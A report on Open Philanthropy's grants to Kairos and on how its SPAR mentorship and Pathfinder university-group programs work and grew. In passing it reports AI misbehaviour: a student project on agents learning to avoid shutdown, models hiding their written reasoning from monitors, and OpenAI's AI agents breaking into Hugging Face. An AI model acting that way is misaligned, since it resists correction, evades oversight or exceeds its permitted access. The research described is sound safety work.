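# Open Philanthropy's Grants to Kairos for AI Safety Research Mentorship and University Groups

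## Who Kairos is and where its programs came from

Kairos is a nonprofit that trains people for careers in AI safety, the work of preventing harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Agustín Covarrubias and Neav Topaz founded it in mid-2024. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has funded Kairos since its first year. One early grant, which Good Ventures lists among its own, was for $886,285. Kairos has announced that Coefficient Giving committed $50 million in 2026 to fund it for two years.

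Kairos developed around two programs. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. ("Alignment" is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend.) Each mentor proposes and supervises a three-month project and chooses the mentees, who work on it part-time and remotely. The Pathfinder Fellowship gives money and advice to students who run AI safety groups at universities. Before July 2025, Kairos offered these students mentoring under the name Fieldbuilder Support Program (FSP). Both SPAR and FSP began outside Kairos, SPAR with student volunteers and FSP inside a larger charity.

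### The funder and its reasons

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities based on evidence of their cost-effectiveness, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). For most of its history it worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures", choosing causes and grants for Tuna and Moskovitz to fund, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). On 18 November 2025 it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving, and put Tuna and Moskovitz's giving to date at over $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Other donors had contributed more than $100 million in 2024 and over twice that in 2025, and the leadership wanted a name that people would not treat as a synonym for Good Ventures.

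Readers have less information about why Open Philanthropy backed Kairos than they had about its first grants. In its early years, the organization published notes from nearly every conversation its staff had with experts. Coefficient Giving, as it is now called, says it did not stay that open as it grew, and that since the renaming each of its funds shows its own featured grants in place of one central database.

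Open Philanthropy has dealt with Kairos mostly through its Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building team. The team works on risks that could endanger billions of people, concentrating on biosecurity and advanced AI. Its name used to include "effective altruism", after the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. By May 2025 the team had made more than 1,270 grants worth over $440 million. In 2026, Kairos thanked the team for "substantially shaping the strategy" behind its expansion.

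Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building* says the team aims to increase the number of people who try to prevent catastrophes, and describes the people the team looks for as possible future partners, critics and grantees. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* gives the premise that relatively few people study these risks or work full-time on preventing them. If that is right, a funder who pays only for research will eventually run short of researchers to fund. This is the reason to fund field-building, which means bringing people into a field and training or connecting them, rather than doing the field's research.

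One worry about this reasoning is that training is slow and may produce results too late if powerful AI arrives soon. Kairos estimated at the start that its most promising participants would need one to three years to make a difference, and it considered redirecting much of its effort as a result. Another worry is that success is hard to measure. Coefficient Giving finds formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants less illuminating when the final goal is something like a lower probability of catastrophe, and relies more on intermediate goals and qualitative comparison. One such intermediate goal is the number of trainees who later find work in the field, but that number can be high even if most of them would have found that work without help.

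### What a university group does

A university AI safety group is a student club. Its main activity is an introductory course, which organizers call a fellowship, with around seven weeks of reading and discussion. It also hosts talks and frequent social events, and shares job and research openings. *AI Safety University Organizing* (Covarrubias and Ovic, 2024) collected the views of organizers from 13 such groups. By then, the number of groups worldwide had grown from almost none to about 70 within a few years. Much of the advice is simple and practical. Organizers at a workshop in August 2024 voted nine to two for doing the readings during the session, since many students do not do them properly at home, and several recommended serving dinner.

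The organizers were less enthusiastic about research. Groups that had tried to run their own projects reported mixed success at best, and some organizers thought that a club without skilled graduate students shouldn't teach basic research skills. They agreed that groups should generally send members to outside programs such as SPAR. Kairos's two programs therefore complement each other, at least in theory, because university groups introduce students to AI safety and SPAR gives the keen ones a first project. However, Covarrubias and Ovic call the whole collection rough early guesses, and one of them was about to announce an organization built on this division of labor.

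Chin and Rodskog (2026), in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, cite a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks in which university groups were the most common influence on their careers. They also count groups at only 37 of the top 100 universities in the United States. Kairos funds their project, so they have a stake in whether the groups matter. The survey also covers only people who entered the field. Some of them might have entered it without a university group, so the survey cannot isolate the groups' counterfactual effect.

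### SPAR before Kairos

SPAR takes its name from the Supervised Program in Alignment Research, a program that the student group Stanford AI Alignment ran. In spring 2023 another student group, the Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students (BASIS), ran its own version. BASIS said it drew heavily on the Stanford material, and it also took ideas from a program at Oxford.

The Berkeley organizers wanted to help technically strong students who had finished an introductory reading course. These courses were common by then, but students had few obvious next steps after them. Clubs that tried to offer research projects kept running short of organizers' time and of people able to supervise. BASIS thought one central program serving many universities could ease both shortages. It also proposed recruiting less senior mentors than MATS, a research training program whose mentors were usually well-established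 researchers. A graduate student with a good project idea could supervise a few undergraduates while the program handled the administration.

Twelve researchers signed up as mentors and offered 11 projects. They came from universities, the AI company Anthropic, and nonprofits such as Redwood Research and FAR AI. One team looked for signs that a language model "knows what it doesn't know", another tested whether AI agents would learn to avoid being shut down, and the Anthropic engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds had students work on open-source software as practice for research engineering. The mentors accepted 38 of 96 applicants. Berkeley students were more likely to get in (17 of 34, compared with 21 of 62 from elsewhere), partly because mentors saw their applications first. BASIS promised to give both groups the same deadline in later rounds.

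Mentors chose their own mentees, often after interviews, and most projects required solid machine learning experience. Students who knew little about AI safety had to take a student-led course alongside the research. Berkeley participants could earn academic credit through Stuart Russell, the group's faculty adviser. The organizers mostly stayed out of projects once they were under way, which saved a lot of work but made it harder for them to notice when a project was going off course.

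BASIS published a list of what else had gone wrong:

- Most of the work fell on one organizer, who failed to delegate it.
- Preparations began only about a month before the semester, which left little time to advertise, and one organizer had expected three to five projects.
- Nobody had thought through each step of the application process in advance, and much time went on emails between applicants and mentors.
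- The program had no funding. The organizers had heard that similar student programs could not get any, and with so little time they decided not to apply, so they could not promptly repay participants for computing costs.

These are the problems of a volunteer project that turned out bigger than its organizers expected, and money and paid staff would plausibly fix most of them. It is harder to tell from the same account whether the program was worth fixing. The account lists three public write-ups, one of them accepted by a student workshop at the 2023 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, but gives no figure for how many of the 38 finished their projects or continued in the field.

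Student groups at Berkeley, Stanford and Georgia Tech jointly ran the next round, in fall 2023. In *SPAR seeks advisors and students for AI safety projects*, Sett reported 18 projects in the round's first wave, most of them in alignment research, and asked for more projects on governance and engineering. SPAR's web page for the early 2024 round, *Supervised Program for Alignment Research*, lists the same three groups as organizers. That spring, SPAR described itself as a volunteer program and opened its projects to professionals as well as students.

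By May 2024 the student groups no longer ran SPAR. Lauren M (2024) wrote in *Announcing SPAR Summer 2024!* that "a small team outside the university organizing ecosystem" now ran the program, but did not name its members. Lauren M also argued that SPAR benefits mentors, a point the Berkeley organizers had only touched on. A researcher with a team of mentees can get more done and learns to manage people, and both sides come away with work to show a future employer. The summer round ran from 14 June to 10 September 2024 and was the last before Kairos took charge.

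### Group support at the Centre for Effective Altruism

Student organizers had for some time received funding and advice from different places. Open Philanthropy's University Organizer Fellowship paid organizers for their time and covered expenses such as food and supplies, but it didn't offer mentoring. For that, Open Philanthropy referred groups to other organizations, including the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports effective altruism groups. Over two semesters, CEA tried out a version of its Organizer Support Program that connected organizers of AI safety groups with experienced mentors.

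*Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support* (Covarrubias, 20 December 2023), a proposal for what should come next, describes a field with dozens of student groups and dozens of field-building organizations, many of which had taken on tasks as gaps appeared. No single organization coordinated support for people at the start of their careers. CEA had stepped in because no one else had, although its groups team had until recently worked almost entirely with effective altruism groups.

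After conversations with people at MATS and Constellation, an AI safety organization in Berkeley, Covarrubias concluded that some organizations already coordinated the wider field pretty well and that a newcomer should not spend much effort on it. The field lacked specialist help for university groups. There was little evidence that such help was worth paying for, so at this stage the argument for a new organization rested mostly on informed judgment. Covarrubias pointed to early signs that field-building at universities was particularly cost-effective, but called even the most detailed models of it "still pretty simplistic" and suspected that they missed important spillover effects.

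Under the plan, CEA would create a role called AI Safety University Group Support Lead. The person in that role would build up a project and move it out of CEA over about six months. The project would give groups every kind of support except money. One early task was to set up a library of resources for new organizers, which Covarrubias thought one person could do in two months, working about a third of full time. Another was to turn the mentoring pilot into a separate program, the Fieldbuilder Support Program, with its own mentors and public identity, so that it could attract students with no ties to effective altruism. Covarrubias also planned for the project to spend its first month winning the groups at Harvard, Stanford and MIT as allies, and to have "a good understanding" with Open Philanthropy within three months.

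Covarrubias took the post, and in April 2024 CEA advertised for a second co-founder. It gave two reasons for moving the project out of CEA. First, AI safety groups had copied the methods of effective altruism groups, and there were early signs that not all of those methods carried over. Second, AI safety groups had no inherent link to the effective altruism movement, so an independent body could reach more organizers. Funding was still uncertain, and CEA hoped to know by mid-July whether it would come through. CEA didn't expect anyone to commit before then, but offered to pay the co-founder for work done before the split, probably at $50 to $80 an hour for someone in the United States. It also left open whether the project would become a separate organization or operate under fiscal sponsorship, in which an established nonprofit holds and spends money for a group that has no legal entity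 of its own. In May, Covarrubias and CEA's groups team invited applications to FSP.

### The launch

Kairos started that summer with university groups and added SPAR afterwards. Good Ventures' stated purpose for the $886,285 grant fits this order, since it includes advising, workshops, residencies and mentorship for AI safety groups but not research projects. Kairos ran both programs by the time *Introducing Kairos* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2024) announced the organization on 25 October 2024. The name is an ancient Greek word for the right moment to act.

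Covarrubias came to Kairos from the CEA post, and had earlier been a software engineer at Rethink Priorities, a research organization, on the team that studied how to compare worldviews and causes. Topaz, listed as co-director in a later Kairos job advertisement, was the second founder CEA's plan had called for. When they took over the programs, FSP was in its second round and SPAR in its fifth. The new FSP round opened on 5 December 2024, with paid mentors, and the first SPAR round under Kairos followed on 10 February 2025. A month into that round, the two founders were still the only staff, and Kairos was advertising for "employee #3".

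## What the grant records show

Open Philanthropy's published records list three grants to SPAR or Kairos, all made between August 2024 and June 2025.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose | Focus area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Supervised Program for Alignment Research | $189,350, later changed to $13,300 | A program matching aspiring researchers with mentors for AI safety research projects | Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building |
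| October 2024 | Kairos Project | $886,285 | Improving the talent pipeline for AI safety through advising, workshops, residencies and mentorship programs for AI safety groups | Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building |
| June 2025 | Kairos | $195,000 | General support | Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence |

The grants total $1,270,635 with the original SPAR figure and $1,094,585 with the later one. Kairos's own two grants account for $1,081,285 of either total, so the revision matters much more to the history of SPAR than to that of Kairos.

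### The revised SPAR grant

Open Philanthropy listed the SPAR grant as $189,350 on its website. Good Ventures describes the grant in the same words but lists it as $13,300, about 7% of the original amount. Longterm Wiki, a website that republishes grant data, also shows the lower figure in its copy of the funder's database, with a note dating the change to September 2025. None of these records gives a reason for the change.

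Open Philanthropy changed other entries in the same month. Longterm Wiki's *Oxford AI Safety Initiative* has an identical note on money for office space. It lists about $18,000, but its description still refers to two grants worth about $30,520. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support*, which covers research on whether AI models are aware of their own situation, lists $444,000, more than the $408,971 in its description. Open Philanthropy was probably correcting its records in bulk, so the SPAR revision doesn't necessarily reflect a judgment of the program.

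SPAR's move to Kairos is the most plausible explanation, though this is only an inference. Open Philanthropy made the grant in August 2024, late in SPAR's summer round. By 25 October, Covarrubias and Topaz were presenting Kairos as the program's new home. If the old team had spent only $13,300 by then, the funder could have cancelled the rest and later changed the recorded amount from the sum promised to the sum paid. It could also have sent the remaining $176,050 to Kairos as part of the October grant, in which case the higher total would count that money twice. The lower total is safer because it uses the funder's latest figure and avoids possible double counting.

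The records also don't show who paid for SPAR after the move. The October grant's description leaves out research projects, and Kairos opened its first SPAR round in February 2025, four months before the general support came. Either Kairos spent part of the October grant on SPAR anyway, or it had money that these records don't include.

### Who received the June 2025 grant

The description of the June 2025 grant leaves some doubt about whether it went to this Kairos. Good Ventures describes an organization that helps society through the transition to transformative AI (AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) by "conducting research, building infrastructure, and developing expertise". But this Kairos organizes research by other people, and three months before the grant its two founders were its only staff.

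The rest of the wording fits, however. In its 2026 funding announcement, Kairos said its "ultimate mission" was to help society "navigate transformative AI" and described its programs as talent infrastructure. *Kairos Project*, a profile on the nonprofit jobs website Idealist, gives the aim of bringing talent into "the fields of AI safety and policy", a phrase that also appears in the grant description. The profile also connects the two names in the grant records, since it lists the web domain that Kairos' *Pathfinder Fellowship* uses for email. The grantee is almost certainly this Kairos, and "conducting research" probably refers loosely to the projects of SPAR's mentees.

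This grant was for general support, which let Kairos decide how to spend the money, whereas the description of the October grant named particular activities. The focus area also changed from capacity building to the risks of advanced AI, so a second part of Open Philanthropy had apparently decided that Kairos was worth funding.

### The handover of university groups

A month later, in July 2025, Open Philanthropy closed its University Organizer Fellowship and handed most AI safety groups over to Kairos, effective immediately. It explained that it generally prefers to move its small grants programs elsewhere when it can. It had already passed the funding of effective altruism groups to CEA, but until then had seen no clear candidate to take on AI safety groups. It now thought Kairos had a strong team and "a substantive track record" of supporting organizers. It also believed organizers benefit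 from more active support than its own staff had given them, and it stressed that it valued student groups as highly as before.

Kairos was only about a year old, and its experience with groups was in mentoring rather than distributing money. It arranged for the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative to act as fiscal sponsor for groups that needed one, so Kairos did not have to build a payment system from scratch.

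Open Philanthropy's announcement did not give a sum, and no published grant clearly covers the money that Kairos then passed on. The October 2024 grant came nine months before the handover, and its description does not mention payments to groups. Kairos could have used the $195,000 grant from June 2025, but split equally among the roughly 70 groups that existed in 2024, it would have come to less than $2,800 each, with nothing left for staff or for SPAR. Some groups cost far more than that. Open Philanthropy gave $1,170,000 for the operating costs of two student groups, at Harvard and MIT, more than its two published grants to Kairos combined.

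Kairos therefore probably had other money for the groups, from Open Philanthropy or another funder. The lack of a published grant is only weak evidence that it came from another funder, because Open Philanthropy no longer has a central database and a later grant to Kairos could easily have gone unlisted.

### The $50 million commitment

By early September 2026, Kairos had reported a two-year, $50 million commitment from Coefficient Giving, about 46 times the two earlier Kairos grants combined. Kairos described it as one of the largest commitments the funder had made to AI safety field-building, but gave no breakdown by program or year.

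Kairos's funding is also large compared with what better-known organizations have received. In September 2025, Open Philanthropy gave the nonprofit FAR.AI $28,675,000 over three years to expand its technical research team, start an internship and fellowship program, and build a governance team, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*. That is under $10 million a year, compared with $25 million a year for Kairos, which had three employees in January 2026. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a $36 million grant to Redwood Research, one of two organizations that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

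Part of the money is for the two programs Kairos already ran. Kairos had kept SPAR cheap by holding down the costs that rise with each participant, such as computing, but now thinks it should stop doing so. It plans to hire research managers to support newer mentors and to follow up more closely with mentees. For university groups, it wants to pay regional organizers who each serve several groups, start more groups at top universities, and send organizers to stay with other groups and learn from them. These changes will probably raise the cost per participant, so SPAR's past costs will be a poor guide to what the new money buys.

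Kairos is also spending on newer projects:

- The Generator Residency, which Kairos runs with Constellation, is for generalists, people who run projects and organizations rather than do research.
- The Global Challenges Project holds short workshops that help people move into careers in AI safety and biosecurity. Kairos took it over in 2026, expected to run six workshops of about 30 people each between June and November, and plans other formats for mid-career professionals and narrower audiences.
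- Talent Commons is a database through which organizations share information about promising applicants and participants, who can see their own profiles and opt out. Kairos is piloting it with several other field-building organizations.
- Kairos Labs, due to open in early 2027, will help people start new organizations, especially non-technical ones.
- A Special Projects team will pursue short-lived opportunities that have no obvious home elsewhere, with "a large initial budget".

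Kairos had grown to 12 people by the time of the announcement and aimed for 18 by the end of the year. The highest base salary it advertised was $270,000, for senior staff in the San Francisco Bay Area. Even if all 18 people earned that much, base pay would total $4.86 million a year, less than a fifth of the average annual budget. Most of the budget must be for other things, such as events, computing and payments to groups, or for hiring well beyond 18 people.

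### The argument over rapid growth

In April 2026, Kairos argued that AI safety's biggest shortage was now of generalists rather than researchers, and that without more generalists the field would struggle to spend large amounts of money well. More money may well be coming. Stan reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, projected that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Only some of that would go to AI safety, but even a small share would be a lot for such a young field.

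Kairos has also shortened its estimate of how soon training produces results. It first estimated one to three years for the most promising participants, and now estimates five to nine months. It attributes the change to a stronger sense of urgency, which has led people to drop out of university or leave well-paid jobs to work on AI safety. If the new estimate is right, it largely answers the worry that training will come too late. But the estimate is uncertain because it covers perhaps the top 10% of SPAR's participants and the top 30% of Pathfinder's, a group that Kairos selects itself and admits is hard to define precisely. If Kairos identifies promising people partly by how fast they move, the estimate will be too optimistic.

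SPAR received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months before. Many applicants cited recent events, such as the Hugging Face break-in, as the reason for their interest. Kairos noticed more strong applications, but their number grew more slowly than the total.

A commenter on the announcement warned against scaling too quickly. The commenter wrote that Kairos should be ready to fire people afterwards, since its leaders would otherwise be stuck with an organization they don't know how to steer. The commenter worried most that Kairos was spreading itself thin, and guessed that it was overestimating how clear the criteria for success are in each new area, but admitted to knowing little about how Kairos works internally.

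This worry seems reasonable. Kairos had two main programs at the start of 2026 and will have about seven lines of work by early 2027. It can count SPAR's mentees and see what they produce, but it is much harder to define failure for a team whose job is to pursue whatever opportunities turn up. Kairos calls all the new projects bets and promises to change them when their assumptions prove wrong. It is also building an operations team and investing in governance. Those steps are sensible, but Kairos can only drop failing projects if it can tell which ones are failing, and the commenter doubted that it could.

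Kairos thanked Coefficient Giving for helping to shape the strategy and for "pushing us to be ambitious." The funder may have been right to push, but it was partly judging its own ideas, so the size of the commitment is also not good evidence that a detached outsider examined the plan and found it convincing.

Another commenter asked whether training more safety researchers could help AI companies move faster. In the commenter's example, AI progress requires one safety researcher for every nine people who make AI more capable, and high salaries attract plenty of capabilities researchers. A shortage of safety researchers would then limit progress, and each new one could let the companies put nine more people to work on capabilities. A university organizer who knows Kairos's programs replied that Kairos screens applicants for real concern about AI, supports policy and political work as well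 as technical research, and helps people think about whether they should work at AI companies at all. The organizer added that because safety is so neglected, the training would be worthwhile even if it accidentally produced one capabilities researcher for every safety researcher. The commenter was not persuaded, and wanted a serious program to encourage people to leave jobs in which they think they are making things worse. The example works only if a shortage of safety researchers holds the companies back, and neither of them offered evidence on whether it does.

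Each grant description is a single paragraph with no forecast, no target for the number of people trained or placed in jobs, and no later assessment of results. The two Kairos descriptions also omit the time period, which the FAR.AI description includes, so readers can't use them to work out how much Open Philanthropy was paying per year. Open Philanthropy may have set goals for Kairos and reviewed them privately, but these records don't show what it expected from the first $1.08 million, or whether Kairos had delivered it by the time Coefficient Giving committed $50 million more.

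## How SPAR and Pathfinder work and how many people took part

Kairos has published a good deal about how its two main programs, SPAR and Pathfinder, run and how many people join them. In both, Kairos recruits people who want to learn, finds more experienced people to guide them, and leaves most of the teaching to those guides. This allowed a tiny staff to serve hundreds of participants, but it also means that what participants get depends heavily on whom they work with.

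### A SPAR round

SPAR runs two rounds a year, and each begins with researchers proposing projects. SPAR looks for mentors with at least the research experience of a late-stage PhD student or a participant in MATS. Senior graduate students, academics and professionals at AI labs can propose anything within the program's scope, while junior graduate students and MATS participants have to stay close to their existing research. Undergraduates can mentor only in exceptional cases. A project has to fit into three months of part-time work, and the mentor has to explain how it would help prevent a catastrophe involving advanced AI.

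The 137 projects that SPAR listed for spring 2026 differed a lot in how much they left to the mentees. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, had data from four surveys of experts and wanted someone to look for patterns in it and publish them. Wen Xing of MATS had already designed an experiment. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives researchers a chance to catch bad behavior early, but models can hide their reasoning under pressure. Xing proposed giving models identical instructions to hide content and varying only whether that content was harmful. It would be evidence of alignment if the models complied less often when the content was harmful, but if they complied equally often, a model that seemed safer might just be worse at following directions.

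Applicants then apply to one or more projects. For spring 2026, they could apply from 17 December to 14 January. SPAR accepts people from undergraduates to mid-career professionals, provided they have a relevant technical or policy background, and it doesn't require research experience. Mentors decide what to ask applicants and whom to accept, and they can turn everyone down. Many mentors review applications as they arrive, so it helps to apply early.

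In fall 2025, SPAR projects drew between five and 249 applications each, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*. The share of applicants who got a place was 13% among those who applied to one or two projects, 20% for three to five and 33% for six to ten. SPAR therefore advises people to apply widely. This is probably good advice, but each extra application seems to have helped less than the first. People who sent one or two had roughly a 9% chance with each, and at that rate about half of those who sent eight would have got a place, rather than a third. People who apply widely probably include some projects that suit them less well.

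Once the teams form, mentees work 5 to 20 hours a week and mentors spend 2 to 10 hours supervising them. Over a 13-week round, a mentee does 65 to 260 hours of research, or about 1.6 to 6.5 full-time weeks of 40 hours each. According to an older version of SPAR's website, the team usually meets every week, and the mentor joins weekly or every other week.

SPAR has not paid mentees for their time. On its older website, SPAR told applicants to assume this would not change during the current round, and *Mentor*, its 2025 call for mentors, still describes a volunteer program. Projects can apply for up to $30,000 for research expenses such as computing. The low minimum of five hours lets people take part alongside a job or a degree, but those who need to earn money will often have the fewest hours to spare and so will get less research done.

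Kairos advertises the projects, handles the administration, helps mentors manage applications and pays for computing where necessary. It also requires a midterm and a final report from every project. The Berkeley students who ran the 2023 round had found it hard to notice when a project was going off course. Written reports are an easy way to address this, although they depend on teams being willing to admit their problems.

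The round ends with Demo Day, a free online conference that anyone can attend. For the December 2025 event, SPAR scheduled an hour and a half of poster presentations and an hour of short talks, followed by a career fair that opened half an hour early for participants. SPAR announced that employers and training programs at the spring 2025 fair would include METR, which evaluates AI models, and the interpretability company Goodfire. SPAR also awards small prizes for the best posters and talks, which totaled $7,000 one year.

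Teams can carry on afterwards, and some projects need them to. Diogo Cruz and Vamshi Krishna Bonagiri, for example, wanted to measure "situational awareness" in AI agents, which is roughly how much an agent can work out about its own circumstances. Their first group of mentees helped them produce a working definition and part of an improved version of a Google DeepMind test. This seems a realistic result for a few months of part-time work by newcomers. For spring 2026, the two mentors proposed a second project, in which new mentees would develop the work into a robust benchmark.

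### SPAR's growth

SPAR has grown in every round since Kairos took it over. SPAR offered 46 projects in spring 2025, and by that fall Kairos reported 80 projects and 309 mentees. Kairos published the fall 2026 figures in its funding announcement while it was still choosing mentees.

| Round | Projects | Applications | Mentees | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 46 | Unknown | More than 160 | Unknown |
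| Fall 2025 | 80 | Unknown | 309, in 55 countries | 13% to 33%, depending on how many projects people applied to |
| Spring 2026 | 137 | 2,400 | Probably more than 400 | About 17%, if 400 is right |
| Fall 2026 | Unknown | 6,000 | Well over 500 (expected) | At least 8% (expected) |

The number of mentees in spring 2026 is inferred from an August 2026 job advertisement, in which Kairos said SPAR had more than 400 mentees per round but didn't say which round it meant. Spring 2026 fits best, since fall 2025 had 309 mentees and Kairos expected well over 500 in fall 2026. That forecast could easily be too low. For fall 2025, SPAR expected to accept over 200 people and ended up with about 100 more than that.

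The acceptance rates also depend on whether Kairos counts people or every application they make to a project. If it counts every application, far fewer than 6,000 people applied and their chances were much better than 8%. It more likely counts people. The fall 2025 acceptance rates imply that between 940 and 2,400 people applied for those 309 places. If the 2,400 applications for spring 2026 were to individual projects, the number of applicants would probably have fallen or barely grown. This would be surprising, because Kairos had reported that applications doubled with every round it ran. So SPAR has probably become much more selective since 2023, when the Berkeley students accepted about 40% of applicants.

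The last few thousand applications may have improved the quality of SPAR's mentees less than the falling acceptance rate suggests. More applicants per place should mean stronger mentees if mentors can tell who is strong, but mentors have limited time to read applications, and Kairos has had to automate much of its own screening and administration to keep up. SPAR also tells rejected applicants that mentors often have more strong candidates than places, and that the difference between accepted and rejected applicants can be small.

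Teams have not become larger as SPAR has grown. There were about 3.5 mentees per project in spring 2025, just under four in fall 2025, and about three in spring 2026 if the figure of 400 is right. SPAR grew by finding more projects, so mentees probably get about as much of their mentor's time as before. A mentor with four mentees has only half an hour a week for each if they spend two hours on the project, or two and a half hours if they spend ten.

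This makes the supply of good mentors the main limit on SPAR's size. SPAR says it offered about 50% more projects in spring 2026 without lowering its bar for mentors. Their employers included Google DeepMind, the UK government's AI Security Institute, RAND and many universities. SPAR had also expanded into biosecurity, which accounted for 11 projects. About 58 projects were on alignment, evaluating models or controlling them, and about 45 were on policy and governance, with some projects in more than one category. Several mentors ran more than one project. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for instance, offered three on how countries could verify an international agreement on AI.

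SPAR may well have kept the same formal requirements for mentors, since more researchers now work in the field and could mentor. But a researcher can meet those requirements and still be bad at supervising. Kairos's plan to hire research managers suggests that it thinks some newer mentors need more help than it used to give.

Most of these figures count people who were accepted and don't show how many finished. SPAR offered 46 projects in spring 2025 and expected more than 45 at that round's Demo Day, so very few teams can have collapsed entirely. But a team of four can lose two people and still present a poster, so this is much weaker evidence about individual mentees. The fall 2025 figures are less consistent. SPAR advertised more than 90 projects for that round's Demo Day, although Kairos had put the number in the round at 80.

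Figures for single rounds are better than running totals for judging what Kairos did with its grants. Around the start of 2026, Kairos reported that SPAR had supported more than 800 people, but the two rounds Kairos had completed by then had only about 470 mentees. The total must include other people, perhaps mentors, participants from before Kairos took over, or mentees about to start.

### A Pathfinder semester

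According to Ogar (2026), in *Pathfinder Fellowship 2026 for Students*, undergraduates and graduate students anywhere in the world can apply to Pathfinder, even before their group exists. They need a strong interest in AI safety and enough knowledge to explain its main concerns to a beginner.

The Pathfinder application takes about an hour and includes two questions answered on video. Kairos makes most decisions without a call, according to its *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!*. For the Fall '26 round, it gave itself six days to decide, from the deadline on 28 July to 3 August, and held the opening event four days later. Organizers apply individually, even if they run the same group, so Pathfinder has more fellows than universities.

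Kairos then pairs each fellow with a more experienced organizer. Kairos' *Apply as a Mentor* asks for people who have typically run a university group for at least a year. Mentor and fellow have an hour-long call in each of the first three weeks, then speak monthly or bimonthly, as they prefer. A fellow who chooses monthly calls gets perhaps six or seven hours of individual advice in a semester. Kairos pays the mentor $100 for the first three calls and $300 for continuing to the end of the semester, and checks in with mentors for half an hour about once a month.

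To help with matching, prospective mentors list the languages they speak and the kinds of group they would like to support, such as new groups, policy groups or groups in poorer countries. Some people are mentors and fellows at the same time. Others become senior mentors, who usually have four or more fellows each. Kairos' *Apply to be a mentor for Pathfinder* describes senior mentors as "a major component of the value produced by Pathfinder". If that's true, much of the program's quality depends on a few people who are hard to replace.

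Theo, an organizer at Durham University, valued getting feedback at every stage of a new activity, from the first idea to the evaluation. Kairos chose which testimonials to publish, and at least one of the others is about FSP. The testimonials are better evidence of what mentors do than of how well the typical pairing works.

When Kairos launched Pathfinder in July 2025, it promised each group an initial $500, followed by longer-term funding based on a budget that the fellow drafts with the mentor's help. The budget can cover expenses such as food, room bookings and computing. Groups that use the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative as their fiscal sponsor get a payment card with a spending cap. Students no longer receive group money in their personal bank accounts, which simplifies their taxes and lets the sponsor see what they spend.

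Some graduate students can also receive a stipend for their time. Kairos had not decided how to pay these stipends when it announced the program, but thought the fiscal sponsor might hire the students as contractors or employees.

Experienced organizers who don't want a mentor can apply for a Pathfinder Support Grant instead. Applicants can submit a budget for the coming semester or year at any time, and they hear back within a month. According to Kairos' *Pathfinder Support Grants*, Kairos gives these grants mostly to people who have been through Pathfinder or FSP, so most new organizers have to accept mentoring to get money. Kairos makes exceptions for groups in unusual circumstances. Groups can ask for extra money for a single event, such as a hackathon.

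Pathfinder combines FSP's mentoring with the funding of Open Philanthropy's University Organizer Fellowship, so students who want both no longer have to deal with two organizations. Kairos said it would fund groups at about the same level as before and set a similar bar for entry, with slightly different criteria. The older fellowship paid organizers for their time, but Kairos mentions stipends only for graduate students. If Open Philanthropy was still paying undergraduate organizers when it closed the fellowship, they probably lost that income.

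Pathfinder and its predecessor have grown even faster than SPAR. Kairos supported about 15 organizers a semester at first. In fall 2025, the first semester after the handover, it had 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries, and by September 2026 it was supporting more than 100 organizers a semester. Part of this growth came from the handover, because students who had previously gone to Open Philanthropy for money now had to go to Kairos. Many of them would have been running groups anyway, so the rise from 15 to 65 is poor evidence that Kairos created new activity on campuses.

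Kairos also says it "incubated" more than 40 groups. This would be better evidence if it were clear how many of them wouldn't exist without Kairos. João, an organizer at Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university, believes his group wouldn't. But organizers can only guess at this, and someone determined enough to apply to Pathfinder might have started a group anyway.

### How three people ran both programs

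Kairos still had only three staff in January 2026. SPAR and Pathfinder together had about 374 participants in the semester that had just ended, or roughly 125 per staff member. SPAR also starts recruiting for each round before research in the previous one has finished. Mentor applications for spring 2026 opened on 5 November, more than six weeks before the fall round was due to end.

This was possible because staff did very little of the work that increases with the number of participants. SPAR's mentors choose and supervise their own mentees. In Pathfinder, other students and recent organizers give most of the advice, and the fiscal sponsor handles payments. Kairos also advertised for a part-time SPAR contractor, at $25 to $45 an hour, to help with tasks such as recruiting mentors and managing Demo Day. If the count of three excludes contractors, it somewhat understates the labor involved.

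Kairos designed the programs this way so that each additional participant would add little to its spending or workload. This let it grow quickly when interest in AI safety rose. A program that paid every participant a salary and provided an office would have needed much more money and many more staff to do the same.

Kairos had too few staff to give most participants much individual attention. If one employee had spent 40 hours a week only on looking after SPAR's 309 mentees in fall 2025, that employee would have had less than two hours for each mentee over the round of about 14 weeks. In practice, the same few people also had to run Pathfinder, recruit mentors and organize events. Mentees with attentive mentors might not have noticed this, but those whose mentors were busy or inexperienced had few other people to turn to.

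Kairos has since grown to 12 people, but its newer projects take up some of their time, so the number of staff per SPAR or Pathfinder participant has risen less than one would expect from the total. Even after Kairos hires dedicated staff for both programs, most of the 500 or more mentees it expects in a round will probably still depend mainly on their mentor.

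## What is known about results

SPAR's first visible results are research papers, because a team can finish a paper within a year, while participants' career outcomes take longer to see.

### Research papers

Around the start of 2026, Kairos reported on its homepage, *Accelerating AI safety talent at scale*, that SPAR had produced more than 50 publications. According to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, most projects lead to published papers or preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for peer review.

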